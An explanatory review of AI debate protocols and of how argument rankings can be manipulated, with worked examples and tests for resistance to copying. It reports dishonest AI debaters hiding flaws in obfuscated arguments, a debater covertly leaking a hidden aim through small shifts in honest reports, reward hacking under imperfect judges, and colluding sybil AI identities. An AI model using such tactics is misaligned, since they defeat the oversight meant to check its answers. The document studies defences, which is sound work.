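People also give repeated statements more credit. *CogBias* (2026) describes this "illusory truth effect", which psychologists first reported in 1977. A meta-analysis found that people rated repeated statements about half a standard deviation higher, and the effect persists even for statements they know to be false. Researchers have also studied correlation neglect, the habit of treating reports that share a source as independent. Copied arguments therefore probably influence human judges too.

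People may still learn more from hearing both sides. Carro and colleagues ran debates on 100 questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides, and recruited 507 people across all their experiments. Human accuracy rose by 16 percentage points after a debate but did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

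Among five commercial AI judges, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. The comparison with people is uneven, because the AI judges started at 85 to 93% and the people at 41.3%, so the AI judges had far fewer mistakes to correct. The researchers therefore also gave half of the AI judges a false general belief about the topic in their instructions, which lowered their starting accuracy to between 50 and 54%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained 7 and 10 points, and the other three barely changed. However, a model that keeps to a false belief from its instructions may just be following them, so it is an imperfect stand-in for a person who is wrong.

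AI judges did better in an earlier experiment. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 after GPT-4o, with access to reference sources, argued both sides. Human accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. AI judges reached 69.8% on the debates, and 78.5% when their instructions described a particular person's background and beliefs.

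Neither experiment tested copied arguments. In Carro and colleagues' debates, each side had three turns of at most 100 words, which left little room for repetition.

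## Rankings in AI debate when one debater writes many arguments

The original debate proposal doesn't depend on a word limit to stop a debater from winning by volume, because its verdict comes from a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues give the example of two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, who advise a person on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. Neither lists everything else that matters about the two places, and a debater who switches to a new answer, such as Hawaii, loses.

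### How a debate narrows to one point

Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2⁴⁰, which is about a trillion. A human judge can't count them. But Alice must also state how many lie in each half of the range, and if her total is false, at least one of those two counts is false. Bob names a false one, Alice splits that half again, and after 40 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime.

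Irving and colleagues generalise this to a theorem. With best play on both sides, a debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question. The judge needs only polynomial time, which without a debate would be enough only to check answers to much easier problems.

In the fire example, suppose the owner of R (the claim that the fire began in the garage) posts five versions of the petrol-can argument. The opponent picks one and objects that the can was empty. The owner produces the receipt, and the opponent says it is forged. If the judge finds that it is, the owner loses, and the other four versions don't help. Competitive human debaters lose points for every argument they leave unanswered, but Irving and colleagues want one flawed argument to be enough to lose the debate. Extra arguments therefore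 add risk. If each argument has an independent 10% chance of containing a flaw that the opponent can expose, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten arguments does.

This rule is too harsh when a claim rests on several pieces of weak evidence. If the neighbour who saw smoke turns out to be unreliable, the charring and the alarm log still support H (the claim that the fire began in the kitchen). Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if its author overstated it. Alternatively, one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. The debater defending H might say that three independent pieces of evidence favour the kitchen, and the opponent might reply that the neighbour was only repeating the investigator. The judge can then check whether the two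 arguments are copies. Irving and colleagues expect this to work when the evidence combines by simple addition, but they are unsure about other cases.

Repetition can still stall a debate. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments with human debaters in which a dishonest debater could keep asking the same question and steering the discussion back to it. Their remedy was to deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing where the debate goes next. If neither debater will accept the deduction, the debate ends.

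### Why the guarantees do not carry over to summed scores

The theorem treats a debate as a game. Alice wins if she can make a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make another, and so on until the judge rules in her favour. At each turn a debater chooses the best available option. A copy adds no option the debater didn't already have, so it can't improve the best choice.

Unlike debate, PageRank rewards repetition, because each copy of an argument adds 0.85c to the score of the claim it supports, where c is the score of a node without incoming links. In a debate, a refutation ends the line of argument, but under the h-categoriser a refuted objection keeps half its strength, and ordinary PageRank counts an objection as an endorsement. If the higher-scoring claim wins, the best strategy may be to post more nodes, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the winner is right.

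Some rules for argument graphs keep the structure of the debate game. On a graph without loops, Dung's grounded semantics accepts an argument if all its attackers are rejected, and rejects it if any attacker is accepted. Its weakness is that a program may fail to link a reworded objection to the existing reply, which leaves the objection unanswered. In a live debate, the opponent can repeat the reply.

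Accurate judgments about individual attacks aren't enough to make a ranking reliable either. Misra and colleagues checked their models' attack scores against human-written counterpoints but declined to treat that test as a benchmark for whole rankings. A debate needs a judge who gets one such local question right, while a ranking must also combine the answers in a way that a debater can't exploit.

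Even without a second debater, a judge can prevent the amount a model writes from affecting the verdict. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Acceptance depends only on passed checks, each of which has a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance were one in three and a claim had to pass five independent checks, a false claim would be accepted about 0.4% of the time, however much the model wrote in its favour.

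### Known owners and hidden sources

In a debate between two AI systems, the organiser knows which side submitted each argument, so a debater can't pass off a hundred versions of the same argument as independent support. The opponent also has a reason to point out the duplicates.

Sybil arguments can still enter from outside. A debater might cite three websites that belong to one company, or a search tool might return five pages that rewrite the same press release, and the debater may not know that they share a source. If a debate has ten AI agents instead of two, several may run on the same model, or one party may have deployed them all. The organiser should therefore record who controls each agent and where each outside document came from. Treating the name on an argument as its owner would let in hidden copies, a problem that citation indexes also had.

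### An equal budget for each debater

Since we know who wrote each argument, an obvious remedy is to give each debater the same total weight, however many arguments they write. In PageRank, this means giving each side half the restarts, divided equally among its nodes.

H's owner has four nodes, H and its three supporters, so each gets one eighth of the restarts. R's owner has two nodes, so each gets a quarter. Before the scores are normalized to sum to 1, H scores 0.125 × 3.55 = 0.444 and R scores 0.25 × 1.85 = 0.463. The table shows how the results change with the number of arguments for R.

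| Arguments for R | Score of H | Score of R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.444 | 0.500 |
| One | 0.444 | 0.463 |
| Three | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Five (the original and four copies) | 0.444 | 0.438 |
| One hundred | 0.444 | 0.426 |

Copying no longer helps R, because four copies move it from just above H to just below. But H's better support no longer helps H either. When R has one argument and H has three, R ranks first although the evidence favours H by 4 to 1, and R would score highest with no arguments at all. A restart at the claim counts in full, while a restart at a supporter loses 15% on the way to the claim, so each supporter that shares the budget lowers the claim's score. Giving the whole budget to the supporters removes this penalty, but then both claims always score 0.425.

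The budget doesn't prevent circular support. If R links back to all five of its supporters, R scores 0.380 and H scores 0.107 after dividing by the total. The organiser would still have to delete circular support or use a score that ignores return visits.

A budget can also apply to a gradual semantics. Suppose one side's objections share a total basic strength of 1, the other side's replies share a separate total of 1, and the argument under attack keeps a basic strength of 1. Under the h-categoriser, ten copies of an objection then do exactly as much damage as one, because each has a tenth of the strength and a single reply answers them all. If the ten objections are different, the defender has to split the reply budget ten ways, so each reply has strength 0.1 and barely weakens the objection it answers. The target's score is then 0.524, compared with 0.667 for one objection and one reply,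 and 0.5 if there are no replies. A debater limited by a budget therefore gains by making many different arguments.

A cap on the number of arguments is cruder but still lets evidence have some effect on the ranking. If each side may post three arguments, R's owner can add two copies to tie with H but can't overtake it. The cap would have to be close to the number of real arguments on the better-supported side, which the organiser can't know in advance.

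Irving and colleagues tested a tight limit on evidence in a small experiment where the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two debaters took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels in total, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The liar had to choose the wrong digit in advance, and did much better without that restriction. A limit helps here because a debater has to choose the strongest evidence, and the judge still weighs what it shows.

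### Many different arguments with one hidden flaw

Even a perfect copy filter would not help against a debater who writes a thousand different arguments. In experiments that Barnes and Christiano describe, human debaters argued about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong without knowing where the mistake was. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

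Their simplest example concerns a large number that is the product of two secret primes. An honest debater cites a fast test that shows the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X, so it must be prime. One of these two claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding out where the factors lie, which nobody can do efficiently. The judge sees two arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains an error somewhere.

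The same trick works for statements in general. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true and argues for both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of them is false. The debater can then split each in the same way, using new even-chance statements, and again exactly one of the four is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 different final statements, one of which is false. An opponent who can't tell them apart would have to check 973 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

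In a ranking, even finding the false statement has almost no effect. Suppose the owner of R defends it with such a tree, and every statement is a node that supports the one it came from. With uniform restarts, R scores (1.7¹¹ − 1)/0.7, or about 488c, against H's 3.55c. If the opponent finds the false statement and the organiser deletes it, R loses 0.85¹⁰c, or about 0.2c, which is 0.04% of its score, although the argument for R has failed. PageRank treats the statements as separate reasons for R, but R needs all of them.

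An equal budget for each side would lower R to 0.119, because the tree has 2,047 nodes. It would also lower R for an honest debater who wrote out a long proof.

Honest arguments can look very similar to dishonest ones, because in both, almost any step that the judge picks will be correct. Barnes and Christiano expanded some honest arguments about the physics problems and reached about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree written out. They conclude that a debate can establish an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find any flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if it contains many flaws.

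*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a protocol called doubly-efficient debate, in which one debater writes out every step, the other points to a wrong one, and the judge checks only that step. Writing out every step avoids the problem of hidden flaws, and an honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to carry out the steps. But an argument broken into steps that a person can follow may be far too long to write. Asking for a summary and expanding only the disputed parts takes less work, but allows flaws to be hidden again.

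The post considers letting the second debater pose a similar question with a known answer, to test whether the first can solve such problems. In the large-number example, the second debater can multiply two primes and ask about the product. If the first debater can't find the factors, its claim to know that the original number has none is no longer convincing. This test fails when making a puzzle with a known answer is as hard as solving one, as with some puzzles built on cryptographic hash functions.

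### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the sub-claims instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she says is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and at the last level the judge decides directly.

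Suppose Alice defends R with a reconstruction of the fire in ten steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each is 90% likely to be right, which is consistent with his view that the reconstruction fails. If Alice picks a step at random and says that Bob's estimate is too low, the step will be right nine times out of ten, as Bob predicted, so on average she gains nothing. In the older kind of debate, Bob would have had to guess which step was wrong, and he would have succeeded one time in ten.

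In every round, Alice's score rises if she correctly predicts the direction in which Bob's estimate for a claim differs from his estimates for its sub-claims, and falls if she predicts the wrong direction. The stakes grow from round to round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late recovers everything she lost earlier.

A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic. If Alice's ten steps are all correct, he can still say that exactly one is wrong, which denies the conclusion entirely while being off by only 0.1 on each step. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require an honest Alice to have a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. A chain of ten necessary steps has ρ = 10. If a claim needs a majority of studies behind it and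 two thirds support it, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to fail to lose the majority.

The guarantee has two parts, where d is the number of levels in the debate:

- If Alice answers honestly, has a ρ-stable argument and can answer every sub-claim in it, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy of Alice's, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average payoff to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. This holds even if her arguments are unstable.

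The amount of computation Bob needs in the second part grows in proportion to q·2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per step. The factor 2^(3q) is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and a billion for ten. The number of sub-claims Alice can make per step must therefore be limited, and the theory treats q as a small constant.

The main theorem in the paper's first preprint had an error. It defined stability using each sub-claim's probability conditional on the earlier sub-claims. The corrected version of July 2026 uses each sub-claim's overall probability.

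Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) had presented the earlier version in a forum post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes praised the technical work in a reply but did not think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. Barnes wrote that it had always been possible to be safe by ignoring every argument that might hide a flaw. The original problem, in Barnes's view, was to tell obfuscated arguments from equally long honest ones, and the new protocol did not solve the original examples. Irving agreed that the work should not change people's views much. The correction does not answer the objection, since an argument in which every step must hold is still unstable.

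Barnes also suggested that the human debaters might have found more stable arguments by relying on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving had shown that, under their earlier definition, stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence. They ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell if the pieces are independent. A debater who copies arguments relies on the judge being unable to tell.

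### A protocol that is as good as possible

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob then computes the claim's fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily a few errors could overturn her conclusion and equals the ρ of the stability condition. If this value is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate moves on to it. The judge checks the last sub-claim.

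Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers on a question support her claim, which needs a majority. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she listed in support. Bob therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding a misdescribed paper if he picks one at random from her list. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support her, one error could reverse the result, and ρ is 50. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding the error, so with a limit of, say, 4, Alice loses because her argument is too fragile.

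With d levels, each run of the protocol catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, and an honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, 293 runs give at least a 99% chance of catching a false claim. A full three-level tree with 99 sub-claims per claim would have 970,299 final statements.

The guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate. It holds for every question instead of on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so training has to adapt his strategy to hers.

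Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it relies only on human judgments and has no access to the process that produces them. To keep the error probability at or below ε, a checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d judgments. The tree of 1,024 statements has two necessary sub-claims at each of ten levels, so ρ^d is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the checker needs at least (1 − 2ε) × 1,024 judgments however it chooses its questions. The proof assumes that the final statements are all different. If they were copies of one statement, a single check would settle them all.

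Copies can still do harm when the sub-claims are combined. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a drug and 33 do not, but 40 of the 66 report the same trial. Counting each trial once, 27 support the drug and 33 do not. Alice can truthfully say that each of the 66 papers is sound and supports the drug, so Bob will never catch her in a lie, however many papers he samples. Li and colleagues assume that the rule for combining sub-claims gives the right answer whenever all the sub-answers are right, and that a person can easily verify this. Going by the majority of papers breaks that assumption here, so someone has to notice the repeated trial before the debate begins.

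### True arguments that mislead

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater who wins with accurate statements while pursuing a second aim through the choice, framing and order of those statements. In the paper's version of doubly-efficient debate, the debater reports probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors. The debater can shift each report slightly, depending on a hidden fact unrelated to the question. Small shifts do not change who wins, but the information they reveal about the hidden fact can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

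The result shows that a correct verdict does little to restrict what else the judge learns. It doesn't show that an honest debater can make a judge accept a false answer, because the verdict stays correct in this model. Holland and colleagues propose checking for small deviations that persist over several rounds, which restricts what else the judge learns more tightly, but not completely.

A debater can change a ranking by choosing which true arguments to submit. Suppose the owner of R adds twelve true and distinct facts about the garage, such as the old heater, the paint on the shelf and the lawnmower. Each makes a garage fire 5% more likely relative to a kitchen fire. If the facts are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1.8, so the evidence still favours H by about 2.2 to 1. But R now has thirteen supporters and scores 12.05c, more than three times H's score. An examiner would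 find every fact genuine, and a copy filter would remove none of them. To correct the ranking, someone has to judge how much each fact matters.

### Training debaters on imperfect verdicts

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports encouraging results from training language models with debate. The models worked on mathematics problems, and another model judged them. When a single model trained on the judge's rewards, the rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. With debate, accuracy rose along with the rewards. Results for prover-estimator debate have been less encouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used it to train language models on long reasoning tasks with verifiable answers. Although they matched the rewards carefully to the theory, they still report misaligned incentives.

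Wrong verdicts during training can cause debaters to make many more mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters who must learn what the judge will accept. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct labels, k wrong labels add only a little more than k mistakes in the long run. In debate, there are problems on which the best learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge but at least on the order of d·k mistakes if the judge errs in k rounds. If a ranking supplies the verdicts, every debate that a debater wins by copying arguments is one such error.

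### The cost of writing and the cost of refuting

Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but whether this is true depends on how the debate reaches its verdict. The table compares what an opponent and a judge have to do about a false claim.

| Source of the verdict | Work for the opponent | Work for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard debate, if flaws are easy to find | Refute one statement | One check |
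| Doubly-efficient debate | Read every step and name a wrong one | One check |
| Scores from the h-categoriser | Two more replies for each further copy of a refuted objection | A score for every pair of arguments, if a model builds the graph |
| Prover-estimator debate | Estimate probabilities, at a cost that grows as q·2^(3q) | One check per debate, with on the order of ρ^d debates |
| Protocol of Li and colleagues | Solve a small optimisation problem and pick a sub-claim at each level | One check per debate, with on the order of ρ^d debates |

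Writing another paraphrase takes a language model very little compute, so any rule that makes the opponent answer each one separately favours the side that writes more. An organiser who wants to keep a ranking can shift the burden back to the writer by letting the opponent name two arguments that it says rest on the same evidence. The judge checks only that pair. If the accusation is right, the writer loses some score, and if it is wrong, the accuser does. Five petrol-can arguments form ten such pairs, and the opponent has to name only one of them.

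To make up for copies that go unnoticed, the penalty for copying must exceed g(1 − p)/p, where g is the gain from copying and p is the probability that the opponent catches it. If p is one in four, the penalty must exceed three times the gain. The penalty for false accusations protects an honest debater such as the owner of H, whose three pieces of evidence might otherwise be challenged endlessly. These penalties don't work well for outside sources, because an opponent may suspect that three websites belong to one company without being able to prove it.

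The organiser can also use the ranking only to suggest which arguments the debaters should take up first, and a debate on those arguments could then settle the question. Copies would still crowd the top of the list and waste some of the judge's time, but they would no longer count towards the result.

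## How to test whether a ranking resists copying

The scoring formula partly predicts how a ranking responds to copies. The response also depends on the program that draws the edges, the rules about who may post, and any filter that merges similar arguments. To test the claim that the highest-ranked argument is the best supported, a tester should therefore submit texts to the whole system, as a manipulator would, and compare the rankings before and after.

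### What a manipulator can do, and at what cost

A test should start with a written account of who can add nodes and edges, what each addition costs, who owns each node, and which nodes are fixed beforehand. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) provides this for a ranking of online services that AI agents pay for. Its nodes are buyers and providers, and its edges are payments. A payment between two accounts of the same attacker costs only the network fee, because the attacker keeps the money. A payment to an honest provider costs its full value plus the fee. The attacker cannot create a payment from an honest buyer at any price.

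Some weaknesses are obvious from these costs before any experiment. If a ranking counts a provider's distinct buyers, an attacker can open a thousand accounts, pay itself from each, and gain a thousand buyers for the cost of a thousand fees.

The table applies the same questions to argument graphs.

| Addition | Public forum with open registration | Debate between two AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| A new argument | Almost free | Almost free, up to any cap the organiser sets |
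| A link from one's own argument to a claim | Free if authors set the links; otherwise the text must convince the program that reads it | The same |
| A link from someone else's argument | The author must agree, or the program must make a mistake | The opponent will not agree, but the program can still make a mistake |
| A new identity | Free, or the price of verification | Impossible for a debater, but outside sources can still share a hidden owner |
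| Nodes fixed beforehand | Any arguments that the operator has vetted | Usually the rival claims, and any agreed file of evidence |

The list should also say whether manipulators can see scores and try again.

### The tests in order

A tester can choose two claims whose order matters and check whether the owner of the lower-ranked claim can move it above the other. Each test starts from the original graph and makes one kind of change.

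| Change | What a sound ranking does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of a supporter | Leaves the order and the gap between the claims alone | The claim gains with every copy |
| Paraphrases of a supporter | Treats them like exact copies | The claim gains, or a paraphrase escapes an objection that the original received |
| One argument split into parts | Gives the parts together the weight of the whole | The claim gains with the number of parts |
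| A ring of mutual support | Gives no credit for links back | The claim gains without any new argument |
| Copies of an objection | Lowers the target no further than one copy does | The target keeps falling, even if a reply refutes every copy |
| Copies of a defender, meaning a reply to an objection | Restores the target no further than one reply does | The target keeps rising, perhaps above arguments that nobody has attacked |
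| Control: genuinely independent support | Raises the claim | Nothing changes |
| Control: a new, unanswered objection | Lowers the target | Nothing changes |

The controls are necessary because a ranking can pass every copying test by ignoring new arguments. Ramji and colleagues point out that a constant rating is impossible to manipulate but useless.

Independent arguments in the controls should resemble one another as much as the copies do. Otherwise, if all the copies are short and all the independent arguments are long, a filter can pass the test by measuring length. Šamárek and Martinek (2026) found a similar problem in *A Graph Approach to the Academic Publishing Network*, where they looked for features that distinguish journals that indexing services have dropped from ordinary journals. They report AUC, the chance that a measure scores a random dropped journal above a random ordinary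 one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Citation and volume measures had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.86 against randomly chosen journals, but only 0.46 to 0.48 against journals of similar size that the services still listed, which shows that the measures had detected prominence.

If a language model draws the edges, the test should start with several runs on the unchanged graph, because a difference smaller than the variation between those runs can't be attributed to copying. Prost avoided this problem in simulations by using the same random draws for the honest and manipulated versions of each account, so any difference came from the attack.

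Tests also need to vary the number of copies, for example 1, 2, 5, 20 and 100. When Prost took the lowest of several signals as the score, five machine-generated papers slightly raised an author's rank, but 20 lowered it by 15 to 51 percentage points. Under a geometric mean of the signals, a newcomer lost 26 points with 20 fake endorsements but 16 with 400. A test at one size could therefore miss a small attack that works or a trend in which larger attacks do better.

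A tester can check a ranking for the continuity that clone-robust weighting requires without knowing which ranking is correct. The tester rewords one copy step by step until it makes a different point, and plots the claim's score at each step. A sudden jump reveals a similarity cut-off, and a manipulator will write copies just beyond it. Berriaud and colleagues argue that no cut-off reliably separates duplicates from independent content now that AI can produce every degree of similarity between them.

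### What to measure

- Copies needed to reverse a pair: the smallest number of added nodes that puts the lower claim ahead, or "none" if no number does. Where additions cost money, Ramji and colleagues use the attack cost, which is the least an attacker must spend to reach a given rank.
- Score gained per added node: the change in the gap between the claim and its rival, divided by the number of nodes added. The claim's own score is not enough, because copies can also work by lowering the rival.
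- Share of total score per owner: the combined score of all nodes that one party controls, divided by the total. This measure only makes sense for scores with a fixed total, such as PageRank.
- Missed merges and false merges: the share of copies that a filter leaves separate, and the share of independent pairs that it joins. Both need separate figures for exact copies, light edits and full rewrites.
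- Rank changes when nobody manipulates: how far a defence moves an honest ranking, for instance as Kendall's τ between the rankings with and without it, plus the largest move of any single claim.

The largest change in any one score matters because an average can hide it. Farach-Colton and colleagues considered measuring accuracy by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of scores. They rejected it in favour of distortion after proving that all PageRanks with a low enough reset probability are close in total variation distance, even when some nodes' scores are far off.

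### A worked example with ten arguments

Dead fish appear in a river. Claim P is that a pesticide spill killed them, and claim L is that they died from a lack of oxygen. Assume the five supporting arguments are independent.

- For P: a laboratory found pesticide in the gills, a farm's log records spraying the day before, and dead insects lined the bank below the farm.
- For L: a sensor recorded low oxygen at dawn, and a walker saw fish gasping at the surface.
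- Against the laboratory finding: the sample jars were dirty. A reply says that the laboratory tested an empty jar from the same box and found nothing.
- Against the walker's report: the walk took place two days before the fish died. Nobody has replied.

One party wrote P, its three supporters, the reply about the jar, and the objection to the walker. The other wrote the remaining four arguments.

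The first scoring rule is PageRank with uniform restarts, run only on the support edges because PageRank would count objections as endorsements. A node without incoming links scores c. P scores c(1 + 0.85 × 3) = 3.55c and L scores c(1 + 0.85 × 2) = 2.7c. The other eight nodes bring the total to 14.25c, so the normalized scores are 0.249 for P and 0.189 for L.

The second rule, the h-categoriser, gives each argument a strength of 1/(1 + the total strength of its attackers). As in the fire example, each argument for one claim becomes an attack on the other. The reply has strength 1, so the objection about the jars has strength 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and the laboratory finding has strength 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.667. The unanswered objection reduces the walker's report to 0.5. P scores 1/(1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.4, and L scores 1/(1 + 0.667 + 1 + 1) = 0.273.

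The table shows the result of each test. The owner of P posts the copies of the reply, and the owner of L makes every other change.

| Change | PageRank: P | PageRank: L | h-categoriser: P | h-categoriser: L | Sound response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.249 | 0.189 | 0.400 | 0.273 | |
| Two exact copies of the walker's report | 0.198 | 0.245 | 0.286 | 0.273 | No change |
| Two paraphrases of it, which the program does not link to the objection | 0.198 | 0.245 | 0.222 | 0.273 | No change |
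| Sensor argument split into three | 0.198 | 0.245 | 0.222 | 0.273 | No change |
| L links back to its two supporters | 0.120 | 0.329 | 0.400 | 0.273 | No change |
| Two copies of the answered objection about the jars | 0.218 | 0.166 | 0.400 | 0.294 | No change |
| Two copies of the reply about the jar | 0.218 | 0.166 | 0.400 | 0.263 | No change |
| Control: two more independent sensors record low oxygen | 0.198 | 0.245 | 0.222 | 0.273 | L gains on P |
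| Control: a new, unanswered objection to the farm's log | 0.233 | 0.177 | 0.400 | 0.316 | L gains on P |

PageRank gives exactly the same scores after two copies, two paraphrases, a split or two new sensors, so the scores alone don't show which change was made. In all four cases the ranking reverses and puts L first, which is right for the new sensors and wrong for the other three.

Under the h-categoriser, exact copies of the walker's report do less harm than paraphrases. The existing objection attacks each exact copy and halves its strength, so L's owner needs three copies to overtake P. The objection does not attack the paraphrases, so they keep their full strength and two are enough. A test that used only exact copies would not show this weakness.

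PageRank appears to pass the tests with copied objections and replies, as the ratio of P to L stays the same and both scores fall only because the graph has grown. But it fails the matching control, where a serious new objection to the farm's log also leaves the ratio unchanged, because PageRank ignores objections altogether. The h-categoriser responds to the new objection, but also to copies of an objection that a reply has refuted. The damage from these copies is limited here, since even if they reduced the laboratory finding to zero, L would reach only 0.333, still below P.

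The h-categoriser has no support edges, so the link back to L's supporters has no effect on it. A careful tester would then try circular reasoning in a form that the rule can represent. L's owner could enter L as a reply to the objection against the walker. This lowers P from 0.400 to 0.391, a small gain from circular reasoning.

Adding two paraphrases reverses the order of the pair under both rules. The gap changes by 0.054 per added node under PageRank and by 0.089 under the h-categoriser, though the two scales are not comparable. The share of total PageRank held by L's owner rises from 40% to 52%. Linking L back to its supporters raises that share to 71% without adding any nodes.

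The max-based rule, which uses only the strongest attacker, gives both claims a score of 0.5 in every row of the table. It passes all six copying tests but fails both controls.

A filter that merged every copy and every part, and a rule that deleted circular support, would together restore the original PageRank scores in the first four tests. But if the filter also merged the laboratory finding with the farm's log because both mention pesticide, P would tie with L even though nobody had manipulated anything. If it merged the new sensors with the old one, L would gain nothing from them and the ranking would fail the control.

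### Published tests of citation and agent rankings

The tests of GRASP left out duplicates, but researchers have run more relevant tests on rankings of journals, scientists and AI agents.

Šamárek and Martinek computed PageRank on the citations between journals and then gave a mid-ranked journal 1,250 invented citations. Its citation-count score rose 84-fold, but its PageRank rose only 8.5-fold, because the citations came from sources with little prestige. They then attacked the ranking with many invented journals, and the target climbed from rank 172 to 12. Testing with invented citations alone would have made the ranking look much safer than it is, which is a reason to add nodes as well as edges.

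Ramji and colleagues tested both the usefulness and the security of their ranking, using 157 days of records that covered 66 million payments worth $6.1 million. The ranking recommends a new provider to a buyer if other customers of the buyer's existing providers pay that provider. The amounts paid along each of these routes limit how much the route can add to the new provider's score. To test usefulness, they calculated scores from payments before a cut-off date and checked which new provider each buyer chose next. Their best version ranked that provider first for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% when they ranked providers by number of customers. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulation cost 20% of what those buyers spent, compared with 0.9% under collaborative filtering, which recommends whatever similar customers buy.

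The result assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's existing providers. It also doesn't apply to argument graphs, where a link costs nothing, though the practice of reporting an attack's price next to the ranking's accuracy does.

Krishanamachari and Rajesh tested AgentRank-UC, which combines how often agents call one another with how well the calls go. In a simulated market, a clique of 5 to 10 agents mostly called each other for 36 rounds. The clique ended with 14 to 17% of the total score under a ranking by usage alone, 11 to 12% under the combined ranking, and 8 to 9% under a ranking by competence alone. Including usage therefore made the combined ranking easier to manipulate than the ranking by competence alone.

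That attack was mild because the simulation drew the results of each call from the agents' true abilities and made the clique slightly slower and riskier than average, which the competence score penalises. The experiment did not include callers who report false successes, though the paper lists them as a threat and they would attack the competence score directly. The paper's check on improvement is a good model for a control. The researchers kept adding successful calls to one agent's record and confirmed that its rank rose.

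*Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a more hostile attack on the Fortytwo network, in which AI models answer a question and then rank one another's answers in pairs. One attacker runs several identities that submit low-effort, low-quality answers, rank each other's answers highly and rank everyone else's poorly. As a defence, new nodes must first solve test problems. The network also tracks how often each node places each other node in the top half. If that rate is more than 1.2 times the rate expected by chance, the network multiplies the node's weight by e^(−λx), where x is the excess over that threshold and λ is usually 10 to 20.

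In a network of 35 nodes, the chance rate is 51% and the threshold is 62%. With λ = 10, two identities that always favour each other keep about 2% of their weight. Two that favour each other 60% of the time lose no weight, so a test should include attackers who stay just below the threshold.

Larin and colleagues report that in their simulations no such attack was profitable when λ was above 10 and joining cost far more than taking part. They give neither a table of results nor the number of identities. Their equation for an attacker's income leaves out the threshold, so two identities that favoured each other no more often than chance would keep only about 0.6% of their reward. If the simulations used that equation, the conclusion follows almost automatically.

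In another experiment, some nodes gave random or hostile rankings, and performance stayed above 70% with up to 30% of such nodes. The paper's most prominent robustness figure is a loss of 0.12 percentage points, compared with an average loss of 6.20 for single models. This figure measures the effect of adding irrelevant sentences to exam questions, not resistance to copies or false identities.

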